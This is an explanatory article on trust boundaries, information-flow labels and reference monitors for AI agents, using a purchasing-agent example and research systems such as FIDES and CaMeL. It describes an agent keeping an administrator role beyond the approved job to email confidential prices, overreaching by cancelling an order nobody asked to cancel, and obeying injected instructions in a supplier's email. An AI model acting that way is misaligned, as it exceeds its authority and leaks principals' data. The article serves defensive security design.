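# Trust boundaries and privilege elevation in systems operated by AI agents

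## What is a trust boundary, and what counts as crossing one?

In computer security, a trust boundary is a line where data, requests or authority pass between parts of a system that its operators trust to different degrees. For example, a web form sits on the boundary between the strangers who type into it and a database that a company depends on. The term is fairly recent. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* finds a definition in the 2003 second edition of the handbook *Writing Secure Code*, but no mention in the 2002 edition. Microsoft uses the narrower term "security boundary" for a trust boundary that code and data can pass only if a security policy authorises it, and in practice for one that the company has defended over a long period. Marking a boundary on a diagram does not enforce it. Before releasing User Account Control, the Windows prompt that appears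 before a program gains administrator rights, Microsoft gave up treating it as a boundary because its own security staff had shown that it could not be defended.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions in other systems. Agents read data of varying sensitivity, act with people's permissions, and access systems that other organisations own. An agent may cross several trust boundaries in a single task.

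### How an agent acts, and where a check can sit

The model only requests operations, and the application that calls it runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the application sends the model a request together with a list of tools and the form that each tool's arguments must take. The model may answer with a tool call, a single structured request to have software do something, such as read a file or send an email. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call. OpenAI documents the same process for its models.

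An agent's action exists only as text until the tool runs, so a check can go before that step. An enforcement point is software outside the model that checks each action and can refuse it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) defines this check formally. Let s be the current state of whatever the policy depends on, and t the tool call that the agent proposes. A function Δ gives the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), and a policy Π maps every state to Allow or Block. The enforcement point suspends the call and computes Π(s′). If the result is Block, the tool never runs, the state stays at s, and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try another way. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. Tracking the state matters because the same call can be harmless at one point and harmful at another. For example, an email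 to a supplier may be harmless before the agent opens a confidential file, but afterwards it could leak the file's contents.

Some of an agent's actions bypass the point where the application dispatches tools, which is where developers would naturally put the check. Anthropic, for example, runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns what ran only afterward. A check at the dispatch point also covers only the actions that the agent declares, and a call to run a script is one declared action whatever the script goes on to do. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) therefore sits lower down, at the host machine's input and output, and the agent has no other channel. That position also lets the monitor hold some actions back instead of deciding at once. Software can stage a file change and discard it later, but a message to another company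 cannot be recalled once sent.

### A purchasing agent and three kinds of crossing

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent in its purchasing department. The agent reads supplier email, a confidential price list, and a contract that the manufacturer shares with one supplier. It can send email and request an administrator role, which it does not hold by default. Three of the manufacturer's employees, Ana, Ben and Chen, may read the price list, but Dana, who works for the supplier, may not. Ben, Chen and Dana may read the contract, but Ana may not.

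A principal is the person, organisation or program in whose name an action is taken. When Ben asks the agent to chase a late delivery, Ben is the principal. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the unit of accountability in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that is still the source of much of the field's vocabulary.

Some crossings run between levels of data classification, the sorting of information into levels or groups that fix who may read it and where it may go. A label is a machine-readable mark that records a piece of data's confidentiality, its trustworthiness or both. If the agent pastes a contract clause into a note to Ana, the text stays inside the company and still reaches somebody whom its label excludes. Such a move may be legitimate. Declassification is an authorised decision to let information go to readers whom its label excludes. Data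 coming in has a counterpart, endorsement, which is an authorised decision to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted for a stated purpose. Chen might ring the supplier to confirm a delivery date that arrived by email, and then endorse the date for use in the production schedule. (Security designers arrange labels in lattices, a kind of partial order, to settle which moves need such a decision.)

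Other crossings are between organisations. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a security domain as one that implements a security policy and has a single authority administering it. An email to Dana leaves the manufacturer's domain and enters the supplier's, even if it contains only a contract clause that Dana may read. After that, the manufacturer cannot delete the text, change its permissions or see who opens it. Older texts can use "domain" differently. For Saltzer and Schroeder, it means the set of objects that a principal can currently reach directly.

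A program crosses between privilege levels when its permissions change. An agent does this when it switches from its everyday permissions to the administrator role, even if no data moves.

One action can cross a trust boundary in all three ways. Suppose the manufacturer's mail server refuses to send confidential attachments to outside addresses unless the sender is an administrator. The agent obtains the administrator role and emails the price list to Dana. That single tool call releases confidential data to someone who is not allowed to read it, moves the data into another company's domain and uses administrator rights to do so. This is a problem in practice because different people are usually responsible for these boundaries. Whoever granted the administrator role may have had no say over the price list, and may not have known that Dana was involved.

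Nobody can tell from the tool call alone whether a crossing is legitimate. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats security as a relation between an action and its context. The context includes the user's prompt, the record of actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the sources that have proved their identity, and a graph of which source may access which. The framework requires that the agent pursue an objective the user authorised, that the particular action serve that objective, that the instructions come from an authenticated source, and that information flows respect permissions. The same instruction to delete a certain file can pass all four tests on one occasion and fail on another. The paper describes what a checker would need to know. It does not claim that anyone can build a perfect one, because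 an observer has to infer from a neural network which input actually led the model to act.

### Elevation and escalation

Privilege elevation is an authorised and usually temporary gain in permissions. Suppose Ben asks the agent to merge two duplicate supplier records, which only an administrator can do. The agent requests the administrator role, Chen grants it for that job, and the agent merges the records and gives the role back. Careful programmers have long written ordinary software this way, so that it takes on extra privilege only when it needs it and drops it as soon as it can.

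Privilege escalation is a gain or use of permissions that nobody authorised for the task. In conventional software it usually means exploiting a bug, a design flaw or a configuration mistake. With agents, much of it is unauthorised use of permissions they already hold. If the agent keeps the role after the merge and uses it to send Dana the price list, that is escalation, because Chen granted the role for merging records. No bug is involved, and the log shows an administrator acting within the role's permissions. Overreach is a broader term for any action by an agent that goes beyond what it was asked to do, with or without an attacker. An agent can overreach with its everyday permissions, for instance by emailing the supplier to cancel an order when Ben only wanted to know when it would arrive.

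Chen's decision is an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person or a second system permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder called something similar a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

They also saw why a program that can ask for more access is harder to reason about. To find out whether a user could ever read a certain file, they point out, one must check the file's current permissions, whether the user can change them, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. By the same reasoning, a complete inventory of what the purchasing agent can reach must include everything an administrator could open.

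### Least privilege and complete mediation

Both principles come from a list of eight that Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for designers of protection mechanisms. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review.

Least privilege is the rule that a program holds only the permissions its present task needs. The rule mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. Security engineers now call the set of systems and data that one failure can reach its blast radius. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege in question. An agent that is only answering delivery queries needs the mailbox and perhaps the contract, but not the price list.

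Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this rule to start-up, shutdown, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. The rule also requires a reliable way to identify who is behind each request, and it gives reason to distrust stored results of earlier checks. If Chen withdraws the agent's administrator role at noon, an enforcement point that reuses an approval stored that morning will still grant the agent access at one o'clock.

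*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, UC San Diego and elsewhere, applies both principles to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. Security then depends on a reference monitor, the traditional name for an enforcement point that every request must pass through, and on the system around it. Enforcement can be split between several points, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy for outgoing network traffic, as long as together they cover every relevant action and the agent cannot bypass them. The requirement is the same whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a model's error or its misaligned aims.

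*Agenra* (2026), a design for such a monitor, acknowledges that even perfect mediation can enforce only the rules written in the policy. If someone has tampered with the company directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong address.

### The confused deputy

A program can also go wrong at a boundary when every check works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare about eleven years earlier.

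Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics and stored them in the system directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the billing information was lost.

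According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who invoked it, and no way to specify which one to use. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. Filtering file names does not solve the problem, because some requests to write in that directory are legitimate. A new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities worked until some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, so they could only choose a file for which they held one.

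The purchasing agent is in the same position as the compiler. Dana cannot open the price list but can write to the agent, which can open it.

### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

Tymshare's compiler at least kept its program code separate from the file names that users typed, but a language model takes instructions and data through the same channel. Siu and colleagues write the agent's next action as a sample from f(· | p, Tr, M), where f is the model, p the user's prompt, Tr the record of actions and results so far, and M the agent's memory. Although the formula separates Ben's request, which is in p, from Dana's email, which is in Tr, the model receives both as one run of text.

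This makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, an agent reads some material and wrongly follows text in it as an instruction. If Dana's email contains a sentence asking for the current price list, and the agent sends the list, it has obeyed someone with no right to give it commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with SQL injection, an older class of attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection by having the database engine treat the typed text as data whatever it contains. David C sees no way to make such a fix inside a language model, because the model only ever predicts the next token, the next small unit of text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt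 injection may never be fully preventable.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further, with an explicit conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences built into the model, though it grants that such defences can cut successful attacks substantially. But a purchasing agent has to read mail from anyone who writes to it, so an attacker whose first email fails can send another.

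Agents often have to follow instructions they find while working, such as the documentation for software they need to use, so telling them to ignore all such instructions would not work either. Siu and colleagues similarly point out that an instruction inside an email can be legitimate if the authorised user sent it and it fits the task. The definition includes the word "wrongly" to allow for these cases.

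The other difference is that an agent chooses its own route to a goal. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Ben may write only "sort out the late delivery", and the agent might then look up the penalty clause in the contract, write to Dana, or request the administrator role to correct an order record. Nobody listed those steps beforehand. The manufacturer can grant enough permission for every route the agent might take, which is more than any one route needs. Or it can adjust permissions during the job, which means working out what the job requires from loosely worded English. A second language model could make that judgment, but this would make the enforcement point unpredictable, and carefully chosen text can mislead the second model too.

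David C advises relying mainly on safeguards that limit what the system can do and do not depend on a language model. He cites a simple rule, from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to a party's while it processes text from that party. Under this rule, the purchasing agent could read the contract but not the price list while Dana's email was open, so nothing in the email could make it reveal the prices. It also could not compare Dana's new quote with the price list, a task a purchasing department would want an agent to do.

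## How do classification rules decide where information may go?

A file permission controls who may open a file and has no effect once the file is open. Ben may read the price list, so an agent working for him may too, and the permission does not stop the agent from copying a price into an email to Dana. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, separates the right to access information from the right to pass it on, and argues that a practical system has to control both.

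Computer scientists started from the rules that armed forces already used for paper documents. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes the US system. Information is unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much it would damage national security if an enemy learned it. It may also belong to compartments, which cover subjects such as nuclear weapons. A reader needs a clearance for the level and for every compartment the information belongs to, and must also need the information for their job.

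### No reading up and no writing down

Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) began turning such requirements into a mathematical model, as part of US Air Force-sponsored work at the research organisation MITRE. In its standard form, the Bell–LaPadula model gives each running program a current level no higher than its user's clearance. A program may read only files at or below its own level (no reading up) and write only to files at or above it (no writing down).

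The ban on writing down is needed because computer users run programs that other people wrote. Somebody with a top-secret clearance can write an unclassified memo on paper, because he controls what goes on the page and the law holds him responsible for it. But as Landwehr points out, a program for displaying documents could quietly save a copy for its author. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system installed in the Pentagon, stopped users from opening files above their clearance, but a hostile program could still copy classified text into an existing unclassified file. An agent under prompt injection poses the same problem, because it has its user's access while following somebody else's instructions.

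The rules that prevent leaks in the Bell-LaPadula model also forbid many safe operations. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed for trusted subjects, which are programs that may write to lower classification levels because their operators rely on them not to leak information. Landwehr complains that the model gives little guidance on which programs deserve that trust.

### Biba's rules for trustworthiness

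Bell–LaPadula protects the secrecy of information but not its accuracy. A program with no clearance may add incorrect text to a top-secret file that it cannot read. Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this problem in the 1970s with integrity levels, which grade information by the damage that unauthorised changes to it could do. His strict policy reverses both Bell–LaPadula rules, so a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. Ray (2018), in lecture slides at Colorado State University, calls the two models fundamentally equivalent because information flows upward in Bell–LaPadula and downward in Biba, and "top" and "bottom" are relative terms.

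A file needs one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness, because the two vary independently. For example, the manufacturer's delivery address is public, but a false change to it could send a shipment to a thief.

Under the strict policy, an agent that can write to the production schedule could not open Dana's email. Biba also described a low-water-mark policy, which lets the agent open the email but then lowers the agent's integrity level to the email's, so it can no longer change the schedule. David C cites a similar rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Biba's ring policy lets programs read anything and keep their level, on the assumption that they handle bad input correctly. That assumption is hard to justify for a language model that can mistake a sentence in an email for an order.

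### Denning's lattice

Classes can be ranked in a single line, from unclassified to top secret, but other arrangements are possible. For example, medical and financial records may both be sensitive without either being more sensitive than the other. Denning showed that nearly any sensible set of classes forms a mathematical structure called a lattice.

Write A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. Denning requires this relation to be a partial order, which means three things:

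- A → A. Copying a value to where it already is cannot be a violation.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could make a forbidden transfer in two permitted steps.
- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class. If information can move freely both ways, one of the two classes is redundant.

Some pairs of classes may have no flow in either direction, which is why the order is only partial.

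A lattice also needs a way to combine classes. The join of A and B, written A ⊕ B, is the lowest class into which both may flow. Under Denning's rule, derived data takes the join of its sources' classes. If a program computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, then class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b) must hold.

The join has to be at least as high as each source. If the sum a + b could go somewhere that a could not, a program could add zero to a and send it there. The join need not be any higher, because if a and b may each go into C, a program in C could combine them there, and forbidding the combination would achieve nothing.

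If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C, so a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is. An enforcement point can therefore check an agent's tool calls one at a time, as long as each label already reflects everything that went into the data.

### The calculation with sets of readers

For the purchasing agent, the simplest label is a list of the people who may read something. If R(x) is the set of readers of x, information may flow from x to y only when R(y) is a subset of R(x), so that nobody new can read it. Removing readers from the list makes the label stricter. The join of two labels is the intersection of their reader sets, because only people who may read both parts may read the combination.

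The price list has readers {Ana, Ben, Chen} and the contract has {Ben, Chen, Dana}. A summary of both has

{Ana, Ben, Chen} ∩ {Ben, Chen, Dana} = {Ben, Chen}.

The agent may send the summary to Ben or Chen but not to Dana, who is not allowed to see the prices. It also may not send the summary to Ana, who works for the manufacturer but is not allowed to see the contract.

Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, do the same calculation but also record who imposed each restriction. Suppose the manufacturer set the price list's readers and the supplier set the contract's. The summary's label is then {manufacturer: Ana, Ben, Chen; supplier: Ben, Chen, Dana}, and a reader must appear in both lists. The manufacturer may add Dana to its own list, after which she can read the summary. It may not add Ana to the supplier's list, so she still cannot read the summary.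 The intersection alone, {Ben, Chen}, would not show whose permission Dana or Ana needed. The scheme suits two companies that do not fully trust each other, because it does not need a central authority whose classifications everybody accepts.

### Leaks that copy nothing

The calculation depends on what went into the summary and ignores its wording, because a summary can carry information about prices without quoting any. Denning gives the example of the program "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero. This is true even when the program skips the assignment, because b's unchanged value shows that a was not zero. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

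Suppose Ben tells the agent to accept any quote at or below the list price and refuse anything higher. Dana sees only whether the agent accepts each quote. But if she knows the list price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, she can find it in ten quotes by quoting the middle of the remaining range each time.

A security system can leak information even when it refuses a request. Denning describes a program that reads a secret number x and causes x violations, so that its owner can learn x by counting the aborted operations in the log. Landwehr reports that Jonathan Millen of MITRE similarly found that rules could satisfy Bell–LaPadula and still pass information through the code a program receives when the system denies a request. The enforcement points in the previous section return an explanation when they block an agent, and that explanation needs its own label if it depends on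 confidential data.

Denning preferred to check a whole program before it ran, which avoids the leaks that can occur when an operation is blocked partway through a run. Nobody can check an agent's whole task in advance, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes.

### Label creep

Under these rules, labels on derived data only become stricter, which security researchers call label creep. After the purchasing agent has read both the price list and the contract, everything it writes carries the label {Ben, Chen}. The agent can no longer ask Dana when the bolts will arrive, even though the question contains nothing secret. Reading more documents can shrink the set of permitted readers until nobody may read the output.

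Myers and Liskov show that combining just two sources can produce data that nobody may read. In their example, Bob gives his tax data to a program that also uses its maker's secret database. Only Bob may read the tax data and only the maker may read the database, so at first nobody may read the finished tax form. The program acts with the maker's authority, so it can remove the maker's restriction at the end and give Bob his form. Myers and Liskov advise giving that authority only to the small part of the program that releases the form, so that errors elsewhere cannot release the database.

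ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest classification level of any file opened in the user's session since login, along with all of those files' compartments. This could overclassify the new file. Landwehr warns that routine overclassification is likely to lead to routine downgrading, which makes errors and deliberate violations harder to notice. A manufacturer whose agent needed approval for every delivery query would have the same problem, because a dangerous request would be hard to spot among dozens of trivial ones.

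Useful work therefore needs declassification, and Myers and Liskov say that every practical system for controlling information flow provides it. But declassification breaks the guarantee that made the lattice attractive, so the whole system's security depends on how it handles these exceptions.

### What a release policy has to settle

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the existing theory by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

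They define "what" by which secrets an observer still cannot tell apart. Let s(m) be the output that Dana sees when the secret price is m. If the policy is to reveal only whether the price exceeds $100, two prices m and n are equivalent, written m ~ n, when both are above $100 or neither is. The system obeys the policy if equivalent prices always produce the same output, that is, if m ~ n implies s(m) = s(n). If the policy allows no release, all prices are equivalent and the output may not depend on the price. This strict condition, called noninterference, would rule out even a password prompt, because a failed login reveals that one guess was wrong. Under the same definition of "what", a reversible encoding of the price list releases as much as the list itself.

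A limit on what may be released can fail if the wrong person controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop that may log up to four digits of a card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for different ones each time and have the full sixteen-digit number after four purchases. Robust declassification is a stronger requirement, under which an attacker who can influence the system must learn no more than one who only watches it. Chen might allow the agent to reveal one price per order, but if text in Dana's email can influence which price it reveals, the release is not robust.

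Classification rules can define destinations as levels or as components. A policy may allow information to go from high to a declassifier and from the declassifier to low, but never directly from high to low. This is a deliberate exception to the rule that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. The exception forces every release through one place that someone can inspect. For example, the manufacturer could allow prices to be sent only through a quotation tool, not in free-form email.

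Rules about when information may be released can depend on an event, such as a payment or a signed confidentiality agreement. They can also cover how long a secret has to last, as with encryption that an attacker could break only after an impractical amount of computing.

Most of the formal definitions that Sabelfeld and Sands survey mainly address one of these questions, so a system can satisfy a definition and still leak information. They also propose non-occlusion, the principle that an approved release must not hide other leaks. Chen's permission to send Dana one price should cover only that price, and the ordinary rules should still apply to the rest of the email.

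### How governments connect networks of different levels

Rather than rely on software to keep levels apart inside one machine, governments often run a network at system high, which means treating everything on it as being at the level of its most sensitive data. Every user needs clearance for all of that data, even if their job requires only some of it. An unclassified lunch menu on a secret system-high network counts as secret until a reliable reviewer releases it. This keeps uncleared people out without depending on correct labels, but it doesn't show that any particular item is harmless.

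A cross-domain solution is a controlled connection between networks under different security policies. The simplest is a one-way link, often built in hardware, that lets data enter a secret network but lets nothing back out. It fixes the direction of flow even if the software on both sides is hostile. It does not make the incoming data safe, since a virus can travel up the link too. The link therefore satisfies Bell–LaPadula but may violate Biba. The sender also gets no acknowledgement through the link, so it is unsuitable for an agent that has to exchange messages with a supplier.

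Moving data to a less classified network usually requires a guard, a hardened computer between the networks that examines each item and rejects whatever its rules forbid. Its content filters can check that a message has the right format, goes to a permitted address and contains no prohibited words, but they cannot establish that it contains no secret. A filter that looks for a project's code name will miss a description of the project, and an innocent-looking number in a permitted field may stand for something secret.

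Stricter arrangements add a person who examines, redacts and approves each item before release. A knowledgeable reviewer can see that a paragraph reveals a secret without naming it, but cannot see data hidden in a file's internal structure and may not know what the recipient has already learned elsewhere. Landwehr uses the term "sanitization problem" for the difficulty of knowing when enough detail has been removed from a document. The problem already existed when people did this work on paper.

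Computers make downgrading harder because an automatic downgrader has to rely on evidence from the machine whose output it is judging. For example, a device that encrypts secret messages for transmission over a public network leaves the address header readable so that the network can deliver them. If someone has compromised the computer sending the messages, it can write secret data into the header, and the device has no reliable way to tell a strange address from a hidden message. A fixed format leaves less room for this but does not eliminate it. Governments use guards anyway and accept some risk, which can be reasonable for short, rigidly formatted messages, but the risk is much greater for free text.

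### A context window that mixes levels

A language model's context window holds all the text it receives at one step, such as instructions, documents and earlier results. Any part of that text may affect any part of the answer. By Denning's rule, the answer therefore takes the join of the labels on everything in the window, just as everything on a system-high machine takes the machine's highest level.

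Ordinary programs can sometimes avoid this. Denning describes Fenton's design for a Data Mark Machine, which raises a program's class when the program enters a branch that depends on a secret and lowers it again when the program leaves. A language model has no comparable exit, because text in its context window can influence every later word until the application removes it. Removing the price list may not be enough, because anything the model wrote after reading it keeps the stricter label.

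Telling the agent to leave the prices out of its email does not change the label, though it may well work, and a better model will presumably make fewer mistakes. If the agent adds a note that its email is safe for Dana, the note comes from the same mixed context as the email and is no better as evidence. A second model that checks the email is a content filter. It may catch a paraphrase that a word list would miss, but it can also make mistakes and cannot show that nothing has leaked.

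Keeping levels in separate contexts is safer, much as some organisations keep a separate computer for each level. One agent could correspond with Dana without receiving the price list. Another could compare her quote with the list and send the first agent only the word "accept" or "refuse". Each answer then reveals at most one bit, apart from what its timing reveals. The manufacturer can limit the total leak by capping the number of quotes Dana may submit, since she would otherwise narrow down the price as before.

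Separate contexts can still leak information through shared memory, so systems that enforce labels on agents have to handle this case as well as ordinary copying. Denning describes the problem with two processes that run one after the other, and the same thing can happen with two agent sessions. The first session reads the confidential price list and writes "too expensive" in a shared notebook if Dana's quote is above the list price. If the quote is acceptable, it writes nothing and the notebook keeps its public label. The second session finds the notebook empty and tells Dana that her quote is acceptable. Every label looks correct, but Dana has learned that the list price is at least as high as her quote. One remedy is to raise the label of everything the first session could have written to, whether or not it did.

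### Sensitivity by aggregation

Label creep overstates how sensitive data is, but the lattice can also understate it when items are combined. Landwehr gives the example of a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified alone, but together they might be top secret. He calls the difficulty of detecting such collections the aggregation problem.

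The join of two classes is the lowest class into which information from both may flow. Joining a class with itself therefore gives the same class (A ⊕ A = A), so any number of unclassified items combine into an unclassified whole, even if they are more sensitive together than apart. Denning also assumes that the join does not depend on how a program combines its data, so a photograph with its caption printed underneath gets the same class as the two filed in separate lists.

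Denning points out that a database with names in one class and salaries in another can control the pairing of a name with a salary separately from either one alone, because the pair takes the join of the two classes. But the designer has to know in advance that the pairing matters and assign the classes accordingly.

Landwehr worried in 1981 that a single database query could gather material from more sources than anyone could search by hand. An agent can do this without anyone writing a query. Suppose the manufacturer lets any supplier see its delivery calendar, list of approved parts and warehouse addresses. Dana asks the purchasing agent a routine question about where to send a new type of motor, and the agent uses all three sources to explain its answer. The reply might reveal that the manufacturer is about to launch a product, even though each source's label allowed Dana to read it.

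## How can data labels be enforced on an AI agent?

The rules for combining labels are easy to compute, but applying them to an agent takes software that labels everything the agent reads, carries the labels along while the agent works, and stops any tool call that would break a rule. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft. Its rules are short, and much of the later work builds on it or criticises it.

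### How FIDES handles a tool result

A FIDES label consists of an integrity level, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the set of people who may read the data. Joining two labels gives integrity U if either is U and combines the reader sets as in the previous section.

When a tool returns a result, a wrapper around the tool labels each field. In an email, the wrapper might label the sender's address T (trusted) if the mail server has authenticated it, while it labels the body U (untrusted) because an outsider wrote it.

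An agent can simply add the tool's result to the conversation, in which case the model's next tool call takes the join of the labels on everything in the context. Costa and colleagues call this kind of agent a basic planner. Its label creep is severe, because one email from outside makes the whole context untrusted, so the agent can no longer take any action that requires trust.

FIDES avoids this by hiding some data from the model. If adding a field to the context would change the context's label, FIDES instead stores the field and its label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as #quote. The idea comes from Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools. In FIDES, the main model can still read any field that wouldn't change the context's label.

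The main model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, because FIDES fills them in just before the call. A call and its arguments can therefore have different labels. If the task requires reading the hidden text, the main model can send a question and a list of variables to an isolated model without tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables in the question. Text in an email can still cause the isolated model to write a false or empty summary, but that model cannot act on what it reads. The main model can also inspect a variable directly, which adds the contents to its context and joins their label with the context's label.

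Before any tool runs, FIDES checks the call against that tool's policy. Costa and colleagues give two main ones:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call comes from a trusted context.
- Outgoing data may leave only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader.

The first policy alone lets confidential data out whenever the context is trusted, on the assumption that the release is deliberate. The second alone limits what an injected instruction can leak, but does not stop prompt injection.

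### Two emails from the purchasing agent

Suppose Ben asks the agent to compare Dana's latest quote with the price list and email a summary to Chen. Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana are all allowed to read the quote.

| Step | Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben makes his request | the context | T | everyone |
| The agent opens Dana's email | #quote | U | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dana |
| The agent opens the price list | #prices | T | Ana, Ben, Chen |
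| The isolated model writes a summary | #summary | U | Ana, Ben, Chen |
| The agent requests an email to Chen | the call and the recipient | T | everyone |

FIDES hides the quote because it is untrusted, and it hides the price list because the list has fewer permitted readers than the context. The summary inherits both restrictions.

The email policy can require a trusted call and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body. This email meets both requirements because the main model chose the tool and the recipient from Ben's request alone. Chen is also one of the summary's permitted readers, so the system sends the email.

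If Ben had asked the agent to send the summary to Dana, every label would be the same, but FIDES would refuse the call because Dana is not in {Ana, Ben, Chen}. It would report the refusal to the model, which could then try something else. Nobody has attacked the agent in this case, and Ben may have forgotten that the summary would contain prices.

The summary is blocked only if an email must meet both policies, so a manufacturer that wants to keep its prices internal has to require both. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let an email through if it met either one. Under that setting, the summary would reach Dana because Ben asked for it in a trusted context.

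### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), also keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how CaMeL refines Willison's pattern by having the privileged model write a program, which an interpreter then runs. For Ben's request, the program would fetch the email and the price list, have the quarantined model compare them, and send the result to Chen. Dana's email cannot add a step to the program because the privileged model never sees the email.

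An agent following a fixed plan can still act on bad data. If the plan says to pay the account number on an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses the account. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy based on those records. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that such policies can express conditions that comparing labels cannot. But the guarantee depends on somebody having written every tool's policy correctly and completely.

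FIDES leaves its planner more freedom because the main model chooses its next step after each result and can use any data FIDES gives it.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data. Let D be the set of possible starting states, and let A(d) be the set of action sequences, excluding queries to the model, that solve the task from state d. The task is data independent if a single sequence belongs to A(d) for every d in D.

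Forwarding Dana's last three emails to Chen is data independent. Summarising them first is too, because the isolated model can write the summary and the main model never has to read it. But if Ben asks the agent to check Dana's email and add a meeting to his calendar only if she has requested one, the right steps depend on what she wrote.

In FIDES, the main model can query the isolated model about whether there is a meeting request and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". Inspecting the answer brings only one bit of untrusted data into the context. FIDES can record this by adding a data type to the label. The lowest type is a yes-or-no answer, followed by a choice from a short list, then free text. A policy may then allow a calendar entry based on an untrusted "yes", because one bit is very unlikely to carry an instruction. A second query extracts the date and time into a variable, which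 goes straight to the calendar tool. Dana still decides whether the entry appears and what it contains.

CaMeL can handle the same task by putting both branches in the program, since Ben's request mentions them. This does not work for a request like "do whatever Dana's email asks", because nobody knows the branches until somebody reads the email. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks and asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named. This meant the file's author was choosing the steps again.

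*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) argues that fixing the plan first is too restrictive. For example, an agent searching a database may need to look at one result to judge whether its keywords were good. In the paper's system, ELBA, the agent writes programs in Haskell, and a type checker rejects a program before it runs if it uses operations that the policy does not allow. An existing library, LIO, tracks the labels while the program runs. An agent in ELBA can start a second agent to read untrusted text. The second agent may use tools, but its privileges drop to those of the text's source. This is close to the rule that David C cites.

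### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems were tested on AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a benchmark that gives an agent 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. To test security, it pairs these tasks with attackers' goals and places instructions for each goal in data that the agent reads. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes.

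Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner with GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES and 20 against the best defence that relied on a model's judgment, which had the model discard unneeded tools at the start. With the checks on, none succeeded against FIDES or the basic planner. (These counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successes and that Costa and colleagues, after reading them, did not accept as real injections.)

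Utility varied much more. These are simple averages of the four settings, in per cent, without attacks:

| Model | Basic planner, checks off | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

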